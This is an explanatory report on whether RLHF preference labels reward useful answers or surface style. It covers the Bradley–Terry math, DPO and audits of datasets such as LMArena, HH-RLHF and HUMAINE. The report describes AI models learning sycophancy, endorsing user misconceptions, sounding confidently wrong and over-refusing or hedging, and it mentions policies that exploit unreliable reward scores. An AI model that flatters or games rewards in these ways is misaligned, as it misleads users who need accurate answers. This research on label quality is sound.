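# Preference data quality in AI training: whether rater labels reward useful answers or surface style

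## What a preference label records and what it should measure

Developers use preference data, records of which answers people like better, to train chat models. A rater, who may be a paid worker, a volunteer or an ordinary user, reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the one they judge better. That choice is a preference label. A preference dataset contains the prompts, the candidate answers and the labels.

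Developers rely on such picks because nobody has come up with a formula for a good answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls preference data a proxy signal for that reason, and adds that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The proxy is a problem because training pushes a model towards whatever made raters pick as they did, and a rater may pick an answer because it reads well rather than because it helps the user.

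Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan that projects yearly revenue of $720,000 from 200 subscribers paying $30 a month, and yearly costs of $150,000. The correct revenue is $72,000 (200 × $30 × 12), so the business would lose $78,000 a year. Answer A opens with thanks for sharing an exciting idea and lists strengths and next steps under neat headings, but doesn't mention the error. Answer B points out the error in two plain paragraphs. A hurried rater may well choose A, even though the user needs B.

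### From one choice to a trained model

Before raters see its answers, a chat model is pre-trained to predict the next word in a large body of text, then usually fine-tuned on example answers. Preference training comes next. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the method that much later work builds on. They hired about 40 contractors to judge the output of OpenAI's GPT-3 and had them rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairwise choices per prompt.

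The researchers then trained a second network, called a reward model, on those choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, and the researchers adjusted it until the answers that raters chose tended to get the higher numbers. The last step used the reward model's scores instead of contractors' judgments. The policy, which is the chat model in training, answered new prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm shifted the policy towards answers with higher scores.

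Raters preferred the answers of the resulting InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. But this comparison again measured rater preference, so it shows that training produces answers raters prefer, not that those answers are more helpful. Some measures that did not depend on preference also improved. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

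### The Bradley–Terry formula

To turn choices into numbers, developers need a rule that links a gap in score to a probability of winning. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards one as A's lead grows. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) fitted rewards to people's choices between short video clips of a system's behaviour. They compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates who will win.

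Turned round, the formula gives the gap that a set of choices implies:

r_A - r_B = ln(P/(1 - P))

If 60% of raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A 75% preference implies a gap of 1.10, and a 90% preference implies 2.20. Training minimizes the reward model's average loss, where the loss for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. With 60 labels for A and 40 for B, the average loss is 0.693 when the scores are equal, falls to a minimum of 0.673 at a gap of 0.41, and rises to 0.727 at a gap of 1.10. Training therefore brings the gap to about 0.41, so in the business-plan case the reward model scores the answer that misses the error 0.41 higher than the other answer.

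The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A reward therefore doesn't measure how good an answer is in absolute terms, and a label doesn't show whether the preferred answer was good. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in preference data is often not correct, only better than the others shown.

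### Training the policy, with or without a separate reward model

A policy trained only to maximise reward would soon write text unlike anything the raters saw, and the reward model's scores for such text are unreliable. Developers therefore train the policy to maximise its average reward minus a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far its probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. A smaller β lets the policy move further.

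*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Under the penalised objective, the best policy gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives the answer's reward as β times the logarithm of (new probability / starting probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels, leaving a loss that a developer can compute from the policy's own probabilities. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and makes the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly.

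Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes training much simpler but does not improve the labels. If raters split 60 to 40 for answer A, DPO aims for the same gap of 0.41 in favour of A, but trains it directly into the chat model.

Developers use both routes in 2026. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of large models, describes a DPO stage for multi-step research tasks. Its preference pairs compare continuations at pivotal decisions, and the chosen continuation may be one that calls a search tool before it answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, keeps a separate reward model but collects no new human labels. It uses an existing open reward model and adds a length penalty. A team that reuses a reward model inherits whatever the earlier raters rewarded, and usually has little way to find out what that was.

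### Value, approval and surface

User value, approval and surface features are easy to confuse, so they need separate definitions. User value is the benefit an answer brings the user, judged with adequate knowledge and after its consequences are known. Approval is how much the rater likes the answer when rating it. Surface features are properties such as length, formatting, warmth, flattery or a confident tone, which can change without altering the substance.

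The label directly records only the rater's approval. An answer's value affects the label only to the extent that the rater notices it, while surface features affect the label whenever they sway the rater. In the business-plan case, B's value lies in correcting one multiplication. A rater can see A's headings and thanks at a glance, but sees B's correction only by doing the calculation or following B's explanation of it.

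Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, drew a similar distinction between things an AI system might be made to follow, including a person's instructions, intentions and preferences. He pointed out that even a clearly expressed intention may be faulty. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applied the distinction to systems that show people what their clicks suggest they want, noting that a preference shown only in behaviour may be misinformed or harmful, and that a person can click on a link without benefiting from it.

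Some developers now write the distinction into their aims. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, says that helpfulness does not mean "pleasing the user". It separates the user's immediate request from their final goals. In an example close to the business plan, a person who asks for one bug to be fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other bugs it notices. The same document warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. That is a fair objection to any talk of user value, because nobody observes it directly and a developer who overrides users' stated preferences in its name may be wrong. Approval is also closer to value in some tasks than in others, and the value of a birthday poem lies mostly in how it strikes the reader.

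Another gap is that the rater is often not the user. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors had not written the prompts and could misread what the writers intended. The contractors also did not know where an answer would be used. Raters don't bear the consequences of acting on the answer they prefer, such as losing savings on a business.

Once a label is in the dataset, its causes are hard to recover. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose A. Perhaps 20 raters redid the multiplication and chose B, while the other 80 skimmed and 60 of them preferred the warmer answer. Or perhaps nobody checked, and a mild preference for friendly prose produced the whole split. Both cases yield a gap of 0.41, but a developer would want to know about the 20 who checked. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) calls a label "a situated record of comparative judgment"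 rather than a measurement of quality. It notes that the datasets open to analysis typically include the prompt, the answers and the choice, often a timestamp and sometimes the rater's identity, but seldom the time on task, workload or breaks.

Careful raters can also differ because they interpret the question differently. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether labels reflect genuine preferences, notes that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who takes it to mean supportive would sincerely choose A, and would choose it again next week, so a consistency test would not flag the label. *Position* grants that raters probably do hold stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. With the business plan, one answer is clearly better only to raters who spot the error.

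It also matters what the developer thinks a rater's judgement represents. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority because they represent the public. Whether 200 × 30 × 12 makes $72,000 is a matter of fact, and a rater who hasn't checked the arithmetic provides no evidence about it, even if many others agree. But a representative public might reasonably decide how friendly a chat model should sound. A single choice between A and B mixes both kinds of question, so Coyne advises developers to split the judgement into separate dimensions.

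### When warmth is part of the value

When a user is in distress, a label that rewards warmth is rewarding usefulness, not just style, because feeling heard can be much of the benefit. *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support for people who had suffered verbal harassment, linked empathic language in replies to recipients' sense of being heard and to their confidence that they could cope.

But the tone has to fit the situation. *Incongruent Positivity* (2025) compared replies to people with severe concerns such as grief and anxiety, and found dismissive cheerfulness in 15.4% of language models' replies and 7.0% of human replies. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) divides support into soothing, reframing and endorsing, and found that endorsing was nearly independent of the other two. So a reply can comfort someone without endorsing what they say. Lay raters recognized some of these differences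 better than others, which makes it harder to train the right kind of support from their labels.

Warmth can take the place of something the user needed, such as accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. Their error rates rose by 7.43 percentage points on plain questions and by 8.87 points when the user also expressed an emotion. The study trained for warmth deliberately, so it does not show that preference labels reduce accuracy, but it suggests that labels favouring warmth could.

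Warmth may not have to reduce accuracy. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) proposes instructing a model to acknowledge feelings in a sentence or two, correct wrong assumptions directly and never sacrifice accuracy for tone. If the user with the business plan added that she had left her job and could not sleep, a kind opening line would improve answer B. It would do little for answer A, which reassures her about a plan that loses $78,000 a year, because the longer she believes that reassurance, the worse off she will be.

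### Where the quality of a label is decided

The rater could not choose that kinder version of B, because raters can choose only between the answers they are shown. Developers usually generate those answers with the model being trained or a closely related one, because labels on such answers are most useful for the next round of training. If both answers miss the error, no label on the pair can reward finding it.

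Written guidelines tell raters what to reward and how to settle conflicts between criteria. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward humility about uncertain knowledge, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. The label format determines how much of a rater's judgement is kept. On an eight-point scale, a rater can mark B as far better or barely better than A, but Lambert describes how early projects reduced this mark to a win or loss before training. Separate marks for accuracy and tone would let a rater credit A for its tone and B for its arithmetic.

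The label then depends heavily on whether the rater has the time and knowledge to check the sum. Someone must also decide how to combine conflicting labels. Ouyang and colleagues mostly collected one label per comparison, although their raters agreed only about 73% of the time. More labels would not always make answer B win. In the 60 to 40 split, a majority vote discards the labels of the 20 raters who did the multiplication. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that pooling choices from people who differ does not recover a neutral human preference, since the pooled score depends on who was sampled and how the fitting weighs them.

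The last of these points is training, where the choice of prompts, the size of β and a length penalty like the one in *Rufus-Air* all affect how much of the labels' slant reaches the user. Optimisation can also make the slant larger than it was in the data.

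## What existing preference datasets reward

Researchers audit preference datasets by describing how the two answers in each pair differ, then checking which differences predict the rater's choice. Raters reward direct, relevant answers in almost every dataset. In several, they also prefer confident answers to hedged ones and favor answers that share the user's views, though the size of these effects varies a lot.

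### How an audit works

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) identifies the traits that preference datasets reward from the data itself, because a preset list, such as length and flattery, would miss any trait not on it. The paper covers seven datasets. On LMArena, a public website, users put their own prompts to two anonymous models and vote. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. PRISM and Community Alignment were both built to capture disagreement about values, and raters were asked to start conversations on subjects where values differ. The Reddit dataset treats the comment with more upvotes as the preferred one. The other two are PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety, and a mixture that developers used to train the open Tulu 3 models.

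The first step of the audit does not use the labels. The researchers use an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. They subtract one answer's list from the other's, then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each difference from a limited set of recurring traits. They allow 32 traits per dataset, with about four active for a typical pair.

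To put the traits into words, the researchers next gave GPT-5 five pairs in which a trait was strong and asked it to name what set the answers apart. A smaller model then applied that description to 300 other pairs. They kept the description only if the smaller model's judgments matched the trait's actual values better than chance would explain.

Finally they brought in the labels and fitted a logistic regression for each trait:

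P(A chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is how much more A shows the trait than B does, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Because the formula includes ℓ, β measures how the trait is associated with winning among pairs with the same difference in length. The researchers convert β into a change in predicted win rate, in percentage points.

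On average, predictions based on the traits improved on chance by about two-thirds as much as a trained reward model did. The share was 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so the list is missing much of what drives choices in HH-RLHF. As another check, the researchers used 5,000 explanations that Community Alignment raters had written for their choices. Of these, 60.4% mentioned at least one of the pair's four active traits, while 33.3% mentioned at least one of four inactive traits picked at random. Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that uses a language model to propose the principles behind the choices, missed the preference for Markdown on LMArena.

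The researchers excluded prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, from the audit because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. The results therefore describe what raters like only on prompts without such answers. This matters for user value because the audit can't show how often raters catch an error like the one in the business plan.

### What a dataset can measure

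Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences, the traits that vary between the two answers, from expressed preferences, the traits that predict which answer raters choose. Raters can express a preference only about traits that vary.

PRISM and Community Alignment show that what a preference dataset rewards depends heavily on where its answers come from. Both gave raters the same instruction. PRISM drew answers from 21 models, and the answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the topic at all. Community Alignment prompted a single model for four answers with diverse values, and those answers differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. A developer can check how the answers differ before paying for any labels, and can replace the answers if they don't differ in the ways that matter.

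### What raters chose in each dataset

The table gives some of the larger effects that Movva and colleagues found, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown formatting: headings, lists, bold | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
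| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 | 11% |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing without critique | +12 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Narrative prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| PRISM | Informative answer of several sentences | +44 | 23% |
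| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10 | 18% |
| Reddit | Definitive answer | +8 | 12% |

Many of these preferences are reasonable. A user who asks for help usually wants an answer, so raters are right to mark down a model that dodges the question. But a label doesn't distinguish a dodge from an honest admission of doubt. HH-RLHF raters disfavoured uncertainty and slightly favoured direct advice over clarifying questions (+7). Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn from this to avoid expressing any uncertainty.

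The result on optimism is not quite direct evidence for answer A in the business-plan case, because the trait, as described more fully, also includes leaving out social and systemic critique. Raters who asked for travel tips or career advice may simply not have wanted a discussion of injustice. Their preference is little evidence of how they would react to learning that their own revenue forecast was ten times too high.

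Raters in different datasets also sometimes prefer opposite traits. The researchers had a language model judge the same 12 general traits in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes raised a response's predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Responses that took a critical stance, stressing harms and negative consequences, did well on Reddit but badly in Community Alignment. Developers often mix several datasets in one training run, and the conflicting labels may then cancel out or change the model in unintended ways. Raters within a dataset can disagree too. Community Alignment's raters strongly prefer lists on average, but the researchers estimate that 18% of them prefer paragraphs.

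### Relabelling the refusals on LMArena

The largest effect on LMArena was users' aversion to refusals, so Movva and colleagues read the pairs where it was strongest. In most of them, one model had refused a toxic request and the user had voted for the other, which had complied. The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of these pairs. The data were drawn from two releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons.

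They trained a small reward model, based on Llama-3.2-3B, with and without the swaps and tested it on RewardBench 2, where a reward model must pick the best answer to each problem. On the safety problems, the model trained on the original labels scored 8.9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, while the one trained with 1,000 swapped labels scored 46.2%. Changes in scores on the other problems, including maths and instruction following, were within the margin of error.

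A thousand labels had therefore led the reward model to pick unsafe answers, and an audit could find those labels. But at 46.2% accuracy, the reward model was still wrong more often than right. The experiment also didn't train a chat model against the reward model, so it doesn't show how one would behave.

The swaps also replaced the users' judgement with the researchers' own. One example in the paper is a request for a darkly comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who is implied to have eaten the other passengers. The user got nothing from the model that declined. The vote may accurately record which response was more useful to this user, yet still be a label that a developer doesn't want, because the developer also has to think about other people and other requests. Calling such labels misaligned is a policy decision and doesn't show that the raters made an error.

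The same swaps changed the ranking of models. LMArena turns votes into Elo scores, and after the relabelling, the scores of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Substance and flattery in HUMAINE

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (June 2026) gives a more favourable picture of raters. In this project, members of the public in the UK and US talk to two anonymous models about whatever matters to them. They then compare the models on task performance, communication style, interaction fluidity and trust, and name an overall winner. The run to June 2026 covered 51 models, 23,707 people and 50,769 decisive votes.

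Prolific had a language model score the conversations for traits such as how well the answer achieved the user's goal and how sycophantic it was. It then estimated how much each trait raised the odds of winning. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The last column below converts each ratio into the win rate for the side that scores one standard deviation higher on the trait in an otherwise even contest.

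| Trait | Pooled odds ratio | Odds ratio with model strength controlled | Implied win rate, pooled and controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieves the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 | 59.8% and 56.1% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 57.1% and 52.8% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 48.5% and 49.0% |

Raters rewarded substance more than sycophancy, and they didn't reward extra length. Sycophancy had almost no correlation with substance (0.04), and the reward for it stayed the same after Prolific controlled for substance, so raters gave flattery a little extra credit whether or not the answer was good.

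Prolific also counted "taste wins", where the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering, and "cheap wins", where a less effective answer won and was wordier or more flattering. Taste wins were 2.49 times as common. However, Prolific puts the share of contests decided on surface features at 6.6% to 9%, which suggests that the ratio covers only about a quarter of all contests. The gap between the two also narrowed, from about ten percentage points in mid-2025 to about six in 2026. Prolific attributes this to models becoming closer in substance, which leaves more contests to be decided by surface features.

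All these figures call for caution. Prolific sells access to raters, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary people judge well. It doesn't release the conversations, so outsiders can't check the scoring. The scores for substance come from a language model that may have the same weaknesses as the raters. If the model also missed the error in the business plan, it would score answer A highly for substance, and a vote for A would count as a vote for quality.

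The sycophancy scores have a similar problem. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that current work does not test whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. The odds ratio of 1.12 measures the reward for whatever the scoring model labeled as sycophancy, which may include warmth that a user would find appropriate.

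### Why model strength changes the result

The two columns of odds ratios differ because of which models wrote the answers. Suppose one model always checks the user's sums and opens with a compliment, while another does neither. Raters who care only about the sums will keep choosing the first model. In the pooled data, compliments will then correlate with winning even though no rater chose an answer for its compliment. To remove this effect, Prolific added each model's general strength to the regression. The controlled odds ratio shows whether an answer wins more often when it is more flattering than expected for that pair of models.

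On the Bradley–Terry scale, the sycophancy effect falls from ln(1.33), or 0.29, in the pooled data to ln(1.12), or 0.11, after the control, a drop of about 60%. The substance effect falls by a smaller proportion, from 0.40 to 0.25. As a result, the substance effect is 1.4 times the sycophancy effect in the pooled data and 2.2 times after the control.

Prolific attributes the missing 60% to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but this doesn't fit the numbers. If the sycophantic models were mostly weak, they would often lose for other reasons, and the pooled figure would be lower than the controlled one. It is higher, which suggests that the models that win more often also score higher for sycophancy. Yet Prolific also ranks the models that rely on flattery near the bottom, and it doesn't reconcile the two claims.

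The control can also overcorrect. If a model wins partly because it flatters everyone, the regression counts that part of its success as strength, so the true response to flattery could be larger than 1.12, though probably smaller than 1.33.

The pooled figure matters most for training because a standard reward model doesn't receive the names of the models that wrote the answers, so it can't control for them and will learn the larger effect. Prolific makes the same point and adds that a leaderboard wouldn't reveal the problem. When it rebuilt its ranking without the advantage from sycophancy, length and ungrounded confidence, the new ranking correlated with the old at 0.99. The models' relative positions hardly change if they all become more flattering together.

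### The limit on predicting a vote

Prolific could predict the winner of a HUMAINE contest only about 66% of the time, no matter how it combined its measurements. A language model that read both answers side by side improved this by about one percentage point. Prolific also had a model explain the votes it saw, turned the explanations into new traits, and scored those traits with the votes hidden. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points, so the explanations had been convincing but made up after the fact. A language model's account of why raters chose as they did may therefore be unreliable.

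The remaining third of votes could reflect qualities that nobody has measured, or inconsistency in raters who would choose differently on another day. Prolific says it can't tell which, because it hasn't yet asked the same people to judge the same pairs twice.

It also found that a single factor explained 65% of the variation across the five ratings each person gave. Most people apparently form one overall impression and then rate everything to match, which psychologists call a halo effect. The 65% is a share of variance, while the 66% is a share of correct guesses, where tossing a coin already gets 50%, so neither figure mathematically limits the other. Prolific still thinks the match between them is probably no coincidence.

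In about 17% of votes, the rater's overall choice went against their own verdict on at least one of the four qualities, so the halo effect is not complete. These raters were slightly less inclined to use the winner again, at 4.27 on a five-point scale compared with 4.52 for raters whose verdicts all agreed. A record of only who won does not show this difference. People tend to weigh the four qualities in a similar way from one comparison to the next, but age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in how they weigh them.

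### Confident answers and factual errors

Two studies from 2023 had already tested confidence and agreement more directly, on much weaker models. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited raters through Prolific to judge summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group checked 900 answers for ten kinds of error, and a different group gave the same answers an overall score from one to five. The researchers estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's text lowered it much less.

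They also mixed in answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters marked these answers as less factual, even though an irrelevant answer isn't necessarily false and the instructions told them to judge facts separately. This halo effect, which Prolific also found three years later, affected ratings of individual criteria as well as the overall score.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. They carefully checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves and compared their error counts with the raters'.

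Raters reported factual errors in 4.3% of answers generated with no instruction about tone, while the researchers reported them in 20.3%. The figures were 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious answers, and 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive ones. Assertive answers therefore had the most errors by the researchers' count and the fewest by the raters' count. Overall quality scores also rose with perceived assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68.

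This test comes closer to showing a cause than the audits do, because the researchers set the tone themselves, but it has flaws. Models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% normally, and their remaining answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The expert counts come from roughly 60 answers per version, checked by people who knew the hypothesis. But these flaws can't easily explain a gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

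### Agreement with the user's views

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether preference labels reward sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 traits, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a Bayesian logistic regression to estimate each trait's effect on the label with the others held constant. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

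No single trait changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped. A dataset can reward both traits, and they conflict only when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. For each pair of answers, five crowd workers, who could not look anything up, chose between one that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed persuasively. The researchers had used a reward model to pick the persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts, so it was especially convincing.

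Workers mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 also usually scored the explained correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the sycophantic answer scored higher 95% of the time. Part of that may be fair, because the sycophantic answer gave reasons, even if bad ones, and the unexplained correction gave none.

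The workers in this test did not hold the misconception themselves. Someone judging an answer about their own belief or business plan has more reason to enjoy being agreed with, so the test may understate how much labels from ordinary users reward agreement.

Movva and colleagues also audited HH-RLHF, and none of the 24 traits they describe for it concerns agreement with the user. Their method uses only the answers, but judging whether an answer agrees with the user requires reading what the user said. Prediction on HH-RLHF improved when they added information about how the prompt and answer relate, so agreement could be one of the traits missing from their list.

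In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. One form of sycophancy, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. But post-training includes fine-tuning on example answers as well as training on preference labels, so the labels may be only part of the cause.

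### Politeness, warmth, apology and hedging

There is more evidence of raters marking down hedging than any other trait. Raters in HH-RLHF (−14) and PRISM (−10) disfavoured uncertainty that replaced an answer, and raters on LMArena disfavoured cautious framing (−21). These answers often gave the user less information, so they may have deserved lower ratings. In HUMAINE, which examines hedging more directly, the answer whose confidence better matched its grounds was slightly less likely to win (odds ratio 0.91). Hosking and colleagues also found that the answers they had made cautious got the worst quality scores.

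Raters don't punish every qualification, however. In Community Alignment, saying that the answer depends on the user's preferences and circumstances changed the win rate by only +1. A model can apparently answer "it depends" without lowering its win rate much if it then explains what the answer depends on and what to do in each case.

The evidence on politeness is much weaker. Two LMArena traits describe almost the same thing, direct answers without pleasantries or small talk, but one went with a change of +5 and the other with −6, so they don't show whether users there reward pleasantries. In HH-RLHF, affirmation and well-wishing made no difference. Failing to respond to the user's thanks went with −5 but came up in only 4% of pairs. A generic closing question, such as an offer of further help, went with +8. Changes this small may well be noise. On LMArena, only seven of the 22 described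 traits passed the researchers' statistical test.

None of the audits measures apology separately. The closest trait, in HH-RLHF, covers answers that give apologies, refusals or pleasantries instead of content (−3), and how much of that is due to apology is unknown.

Whether raters reward warmth depends on the setting. PRISM raters rewarded generic emotional support without practical advice (+7), and Reddit users rewarded encouragement or anecdotes (+10). In Community Alignment, where people asked for practical suggestions, raters penalized a focus on emotions and well-being (−5). HH-RLHF raters preferred substantive advice to brief, enthusiastic affirmation (+6). HUMAINE raters rewarded engagement (odds ratio 1.31), and the ratio fell only to 1.23 after Prolific accounted for substance. Prolific counts engagement as a real part of quality, distinct from agreeableness.

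For the business plan, this means answer A's confident tone and agreement with the user probably help it more than its polite opening does. There is little direct evidence for the common complaint that raters simply reward good manners.

### Why the audits disagree about length and formatting

Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. Prolific found that length made almost no difference or counted slightly against an answer. Movva and colleagues held length constant, so their results can't resolve this disagreement.

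Both results could have been right at the time. Models in 2023 often gave thin answers, and a longer one was more likely to contain what the user needed. By 2026 most answers covered the basics, and extra words were more often padding. HUMAINE users praised some models for thorough answers but complained about walls of text from the same models. The studies also used different tasks. Hosking and colleagues set fixed writing tasks and collected scores for single answers, while HUMAINE users held whole conversations on subjects they chose.

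Preferences for formatting vary between datasets, even within one audit. Markdown did well on LMArena and prose did very badly in Community Alignment, but in PRISM a single answer without lists or steps was associated with +5. PRISM raters discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, which suit bullet points less well than a travel plan does. Lists can also make an answer more useful. One Community Alignment rater, choosing between bike tours, said the list format made the route easier to understand. Prolific gives no separate figure for formatting.

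The Markdown result on LMArena also comes from pooled data. Movva and colleagues adjusted for length but not for which model wrote the answer. If stronger models use more Markdown, some of the 19 points are due to their better content. Statistical style control, which adjusts rankings for length and formatting, may make the opposite error and remove credit for good content that happens to come with headings.

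Community Alignment avoids this problem because one model wrote all the answers. But its creators asked that model for answers with different values, and the prose answers may also have been vaguer or more philosophical. The researchers tested each trait in a separate regression that controlled only for length, so the 48-point penalty for prose may include penalties for other traits that tend to accompany it. Isolating the effect of formatting would require showing raters the same text with and without the lists.

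A model can learn a trait from preference labels even if that trait didn't cause the raters' choices. In Community Alignment, stressing environmental sustainability was associated with a value of −34. Three-quarters of the raters described their politics as centre or left, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. The examples suggest that the sustainability advice was irrelevant to what users asked. When a user asked what to wear to a formal event, one answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for environmental reasons. Raters had good reason to choose the other answer, but a reward model trained on those labels may still give lower scores to answers that stress sustainability when a user asks for it.

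## Annotation guidelines: what raters are told to reward

Some of the preferences in these audits may come from the raters' instructions. HH-RLHF raters slightly favoured direct advice over clarifying questions, as Anthropic had asked them to. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the dataset, includes an example from those instructions. A user asks how to introduce a new dog to their cat, and the model replies that the pets sound cute and asks for a description. Anthropic told raters that this reply is friendly but indirect, because the model doesn't need a description to begin helping.

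### What developers have asked for

Published guidelines differ mainly in how much they leave to the rater's judgment. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" and gave examples of each. Being helpful included answering the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded. Anthropic asked raters to choose the more helpful and honest response, and largely let them decide for themselves what counted as helpful. When Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, it wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, so a rater judging helpfulness didn't also have to weigh the danger of content such as bomb-making instructions.

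*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains the most recent and most detailed of these guidelines. It prints the rater instructions for an open dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA. The instructions describe every point on five rating scales and then explain how to turn the ratings into a preference.

Anthropic's instructions to raters were less open than its general approach suggests. They linked to an expanded version, which the table compares with two other sets of guidelines.

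| | InstructGPT, final evaluations | HH-RLHF, expanded instructions | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Treat people with "kindness, respect and consideration" | Always polite and friendly, with empathy for personal problems | Not one of the five scales |
| Length | No "overly long or rambling answers" | Concise for practical requests, without "unnecessary chatter" | Usually "no direct impact", but the shorter answer wins a tie |
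| Truthfulness | Accurate and not misleading | Fact-check specific claims and distrust web links | Web searches encouraged; accuracy ranks just below following instructions |
| Conflicts between criteria | Truthfulness and harmlessness usually come before helpfulness | Use "your overall judgment" | A ranked list of criteria |

Developers also publish documents about how the finished model should behave. When OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024, it said it intended to use the document as guidelines for the researchers and raters who create training data. That stated intention doesn't show how much of the current version raters work from. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also describes good behaviour, such as mentioning bugs the user didn't ask about. Raters need more than a description of good behaviour, because they often have to choose between two answers that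 both fall short.

### Rules for conflicts

For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told raters that the more truthful and harmless answer should usually rank higher. A more helpful answer could still win, but only if it was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and didn't concern a high-stakes matter such as a loan application or medical advice. When two answers were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, raters had to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or call it a tie if they couldn't tell. In borderline cases they could ask themselves which answer they would "rather receive from a customer assistant".

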